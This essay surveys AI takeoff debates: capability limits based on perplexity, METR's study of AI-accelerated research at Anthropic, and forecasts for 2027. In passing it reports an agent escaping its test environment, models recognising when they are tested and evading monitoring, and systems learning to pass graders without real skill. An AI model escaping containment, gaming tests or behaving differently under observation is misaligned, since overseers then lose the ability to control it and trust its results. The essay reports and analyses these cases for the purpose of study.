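Averaging over theories matters because the most likely one may be wrong. Suppose a company's AI agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant. The risk of an accident is 0.1% under a theory with a 90% probability of being right, and 50% under a theory with a 10% probability. Someone who trusted only the more likely theory would approve the change, but the average risk, weighted by probability, is about 5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI to estimate risk this way and block other systems' actions when the risk of harm is too high.

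A Scientist AI could be as intelligent as its developers can make it, and could cover all of science. But as with any other tool, a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to make a company rich and having a program carry out the answer. The design might keep the AI from developing hidden goals, but people could still supply goals of their own. The owners would have to control who uses it and for what, and a less scrupulous competitor could sell the agent.

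### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that the leading AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would loosen the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal would not keep AI narrow, since a system below the limit could be as general as its developers liked.

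Their suggested yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier, is *perplexity*. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, after the main stage of training (pretraining) and before reinforcement learning. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

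Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but objected to using this one as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with an overall ability score that Anthropic uses internally:

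| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's own data show a similar pattern. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, so nearly all of the improvement in between came from later stages of training.

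Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training methods so that the score gets worse while the model stays just as capable (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). He argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

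Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, which train and test on different data. He proposed combining it with other measurements, so Kaplan's figures are decisive only against using perplexity alone. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but not easy to measure either. He notes that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

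Even if capability could be measured perfectly, somebody would have to enforce the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". Companies want a common limit so that they don't fall behind by holding back alone, but the same competition gives each of them a reason to exceed it in secret.

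Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Inspectors with legal powers could catch a company that misreported its scores, but only in countries that passed such a law.

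## Would automating known tasks set off a takeoff?

Companies could automate bookkeeping or claims handling with little risk of a takeoff, because better bookkeeping doesn't lead to better bookkeeping machines. But if machine learning can take over AI research, AI could speed up its own development. People could then set out to automate only known tasks and still end up with a takeoff. Whether this would happen depends on how much of AI research machines can learn to do, and how much faster the research would then go.

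### From Good to Drexler

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

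Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, the second adds 5, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machines will keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points. Good's argument also assumes a machine that beats people at everything, and automating known tasks would not produce one.

François Chollet argued against the idea in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), two years before he made his argument about known tasks. He said that intelligence works only with a suitable body and surroundings, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus would survive more than a few days. Most of what people can do also depends on tools, books and other people, so a cleverer brain on its own might not achieve much more. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments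 and methods, yet in Chollet's view it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

Chollet's point about science is a good reason to expect diminishing returns. But the feedback would be much more direct than it has been in sciences like physics, where a discovery doesn't produce more physicists. A discovery that halves the cost of running an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many almost immediately.

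Eric Drexler, who proposed a world of separate AI services, argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't need Good's all-round machine. AI research consists of separate jobs, such as devising training algorithms, designing chips and writing benchmarks, and none of them requires competence at everything. He reasons that if machines can take over any set of human tasks, they can eventually take over all of these jobs.

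Chollet disputes that condition. Still, Drexler's argument means that anyone who expects machines without general intelligence to take over most skilled work, but not AI research, has to explain what makes AI research different.

### How much of AI research could a machine learn?

Much of AI research looks learnable. Writing training code, starting experiments and finding out why one has crashed all have known methods, and the results can be checked quickly. Deciding which idea should get most of a company's chips for a month is harder to learn, because there are few past examples and the results arrive late.

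AI may be able to answer open research questions if it has a reliable way to check answers, as it did in mathematics. Pretraining researchers have such a check in perplexity, which a computer can calculate automatically. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, adds that people in his field have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks AI could conceivably produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as it suddenly began solving open problems in mathematics. He acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. This could slow progress a lot, since a method that works on a small network may fail on a large one, and a full-scale test is slow and expensive.

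People still direct the research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that staff said AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant. METR also saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

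### What the remaining tasks do to the total

Suppose machines take over most of the tasks in a process but not all of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed how the remaining tasks can hold everything back. Economists call such tasks *weak links*. A simple version of their model makes output *Y* the harmonic mean of the amounts $x_i$ that people or machines produce of each of *n* tasks:

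$$Y=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{x_i}\right)^{-1}$$

At first people divide their time equally among the tasks, and every $x_i$ is 1, as is *Y*. Then machines start doing 90% of the tasks in unlimited amounts. Those tasks now add nothing to the average of $1/x_i$, which falls from 1 to 0.1. If the people who did the automated tasks keep doing them, although it no longer helps, output rises 10-fold. If they all move to the remaining tenth, each of those tasks gets ten times as much work, the average falls to 0.01, and output rises to 100 times its original level.

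| Share of tasks made free | Maximum output if people stay at their old tasks | Maximum output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

People who expect a takeoff can accept this table as easily as people who don't. A single task that machines haven't taken over is enough to limit output, but the limit rises very quickly as machines take over the last few tasks, and disappears if they take over all of them.

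*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, fits a more detailed model to the history of American automation. In their model, automation speeds up economic growth, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. These figures depend on the pace of past automation, so they will be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

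Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps, and adoption may require firms to reorganise. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also take decades to transform the economy. Their argument is strong for hospitals and banks but much weaker for AI companies, whose researchers can start using a new model as soon as it works.

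### When does feedback speed itself up?

The weak-link formula shows how much one round of automation can achieve. In a takeoff, each improvement also has to make the next one come sooner. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If its efficiency *A* doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let *E* be the total research effort so far, and let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever *E* doubles. In suitable units:

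$$A=E^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=A$$

Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{(1-r)/r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (*r*) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

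Each doubling takes less time than the last only if *r* is greater than 1. When *r* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months, so something it leaves out would have to stop the process before then.

One thing it leaves out is that researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which *L* is research labour and *C* is the computing power available for research:

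$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

If *C* is fixed, doubling labour speeds up progress by only 46%, and *r* must exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. Better methods might reduce the resources each experiment needs, which would lower that threshold.

Nobody knows how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. In Greenblatt's equation, a thousand times as much labour with the same chips speeds up progress about 45-fold. If labour and chips instead combine as an equally weighted harmonic mean, the same increase in labour doesn't quite double the speed. With ten times as much labour, progress is 3.5 times as fast under the first formula and 1.8 times as fast under the second. The two formulas differ much less for the modest gains that companies may have seen so far than for the gains a takeoff would need, so it is hard to tell from early data which one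 is right.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on feedback comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which used internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

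This result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. "Twice as fast" makes sense only if every point on the scale represents the same amount of ability, as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature, and no existing measure of AI has this property. We can therefore be more confident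 that models have improved than that their rate of improvement has doubled.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much research labour would have to speed up to produce this acceleration. AI improves through better methods and more training compute. If each normally provides half of the growth and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the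 total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally to finding better methods, so labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings her estimate to about ten times.

She imagines every researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. But METR considered these polls very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower.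 The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

Tadepalli gives a different reason to doubt METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra chips reduces AI's share to less than 50%. Greenblatt's equation roughly shows why. If labour and chips grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

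For a takeoff, it matters whether the gain came from faster researchers or from added chips, because a company can copy an AI researcher in moments but has to buy chips and find the electricity to run them. This holds even though one could argue that AI caused the whole gain, since the chips were worth adding only because AI had made researchers faster.

A doubling of the pace could be the start of a takeoff or a one-time gain. Under the weak-link formula, output would double if just 29% of research tasks became free and the staff moved to the rest. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

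### A threshold met in expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

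On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The statement is therefore a forecast by people with access to secret data, and adds little to METR's evidence that progress has already doubled. The company's interests could also bias the statement in either direction, since rapid progress may attract investors but worry regulators.

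### Two other curves

METR also measures the length of the tasks that models can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

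That works out to growth of about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, already put the current rate at tenfold, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's original estimate. The growth is very fast, but it doesn't seem to have sped up during 2026, when feedback from AI research should have been strongest. This measure could easily miss a recent change, because it leaves out the best internal models and METR has had to replace tasks that became too easy.

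OpenAI's perplexity figures show a much sharper acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes most of this apparent takeoff to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March, it released a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then train larger models on computing power it had not yet fully used. This is the most convincing explanation so far, and it requires no feedback from AI. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby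 Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

### More code, but not much more software

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. For example, if coding and everything else each had a weight of one half in an equation like Greenblatt's, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times as much research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

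A commenter on Kwa's note argues that if the non-coding part of the job were a strict bottleneck, researchers who used to spend half their time on it could at most double their useful code, however fast they wrote it. So either the bottleneck is not strict, or much of the extra code is worth less than before. The commenter adds that the code could be worth less if teams try out many more product ideas in code but find good ones no more often.

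Evidence from other companies supports this. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They also found that downloads did not rise to match. If coding activity combined with everything else as in Greenblatt's equation, the 180% and 30% figures would give coding a weight of only about a quarter.

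This finding is good evidence that ordinary software has weak links, such as deciding what to build and persuading people to use it. AI research has fewer of them, because a company can use a better training method as soon as it works, even if no customer hears of it. But the finding is still a good reason not to measure the speed of a laboratory's research by how much code it writes.

### Could AI research race ahead of everything else?

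In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that superintelligence would quickly follow. He thinks machines, like people, become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the material for machines to practise most kinds of work. Software is an exception because programmers' work is itself recorded as text. For negotiation, the internet mostly has advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

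Reed argues that learning from fewer examples wouldn't be enough, because many tasks have no examples at all. He also rejects simulations, because researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated market was realistic, and some of the information doesn't exist until real customers make choices. Even in software, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. AI that improved itself against such tests would appear to approach superintelligence when it was mostly learning to pass them.

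One objection is that a machine able to learn on the job wouldn't need to practise beforehand. Reed doubts that AI researchers could design such a machine without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But more than a billion people use AI companies' products, and some of them bring real problems from their work. Reed's argument therefore supports the claim that progress would depend on widespread use more strongly than the claim that progress would be slow.

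He also assumes that developers have to add abilities one at a time. According to Reed, the company Mechanize has an engineer spend about a week building a practice environment to fix a single failure in a model. Pachocki, by contrast, writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities, such as groundbreaking mathematics, would appear at which level of perplexity during pretraining. If improvements in pretraining bring many new abilities at once, automating pretraining research alone could improve AI at many tasks.

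AI's performance in mathematics can't settle this disagreement, because Reed would expect AI to do well in a field with plenty of text and exact checks. Testing each new base model on work that has neither, such as running a small business for a year, would be more informative, as long as developers haven't trained it for that work.

Even if Reed is right, AI could still improve explosively at software, mathematics and AI research while staying mediocre at negotiation. That would be a takeoff without superintelligence, and companies could set it off by automating only work that machines can check.

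### Forecasts for 2027

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published new forecasts. All the forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and greatly slow AI development. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now put the probability that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

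Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their change of mind doesn't independently confirm METR's finding. It does suggest that close observers had been too cautious. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and got similar dates. On his projection, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research would be close to fully automated by the end of the year. But a trend can accelerate without any feedback. Todd gives an example from the spring of 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three-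 to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster only because Anthropic had become a larger part of it.

METR could test the forecasts by repeating its study at the end of 2027 and separating the effect of AI labour from that of extra chips for experiments. If AI labour alone had raised the pace to four or five times the old rate, a takeoff would be the most natural explanation. If the pace were still about double, weak links would probably be holding it back.
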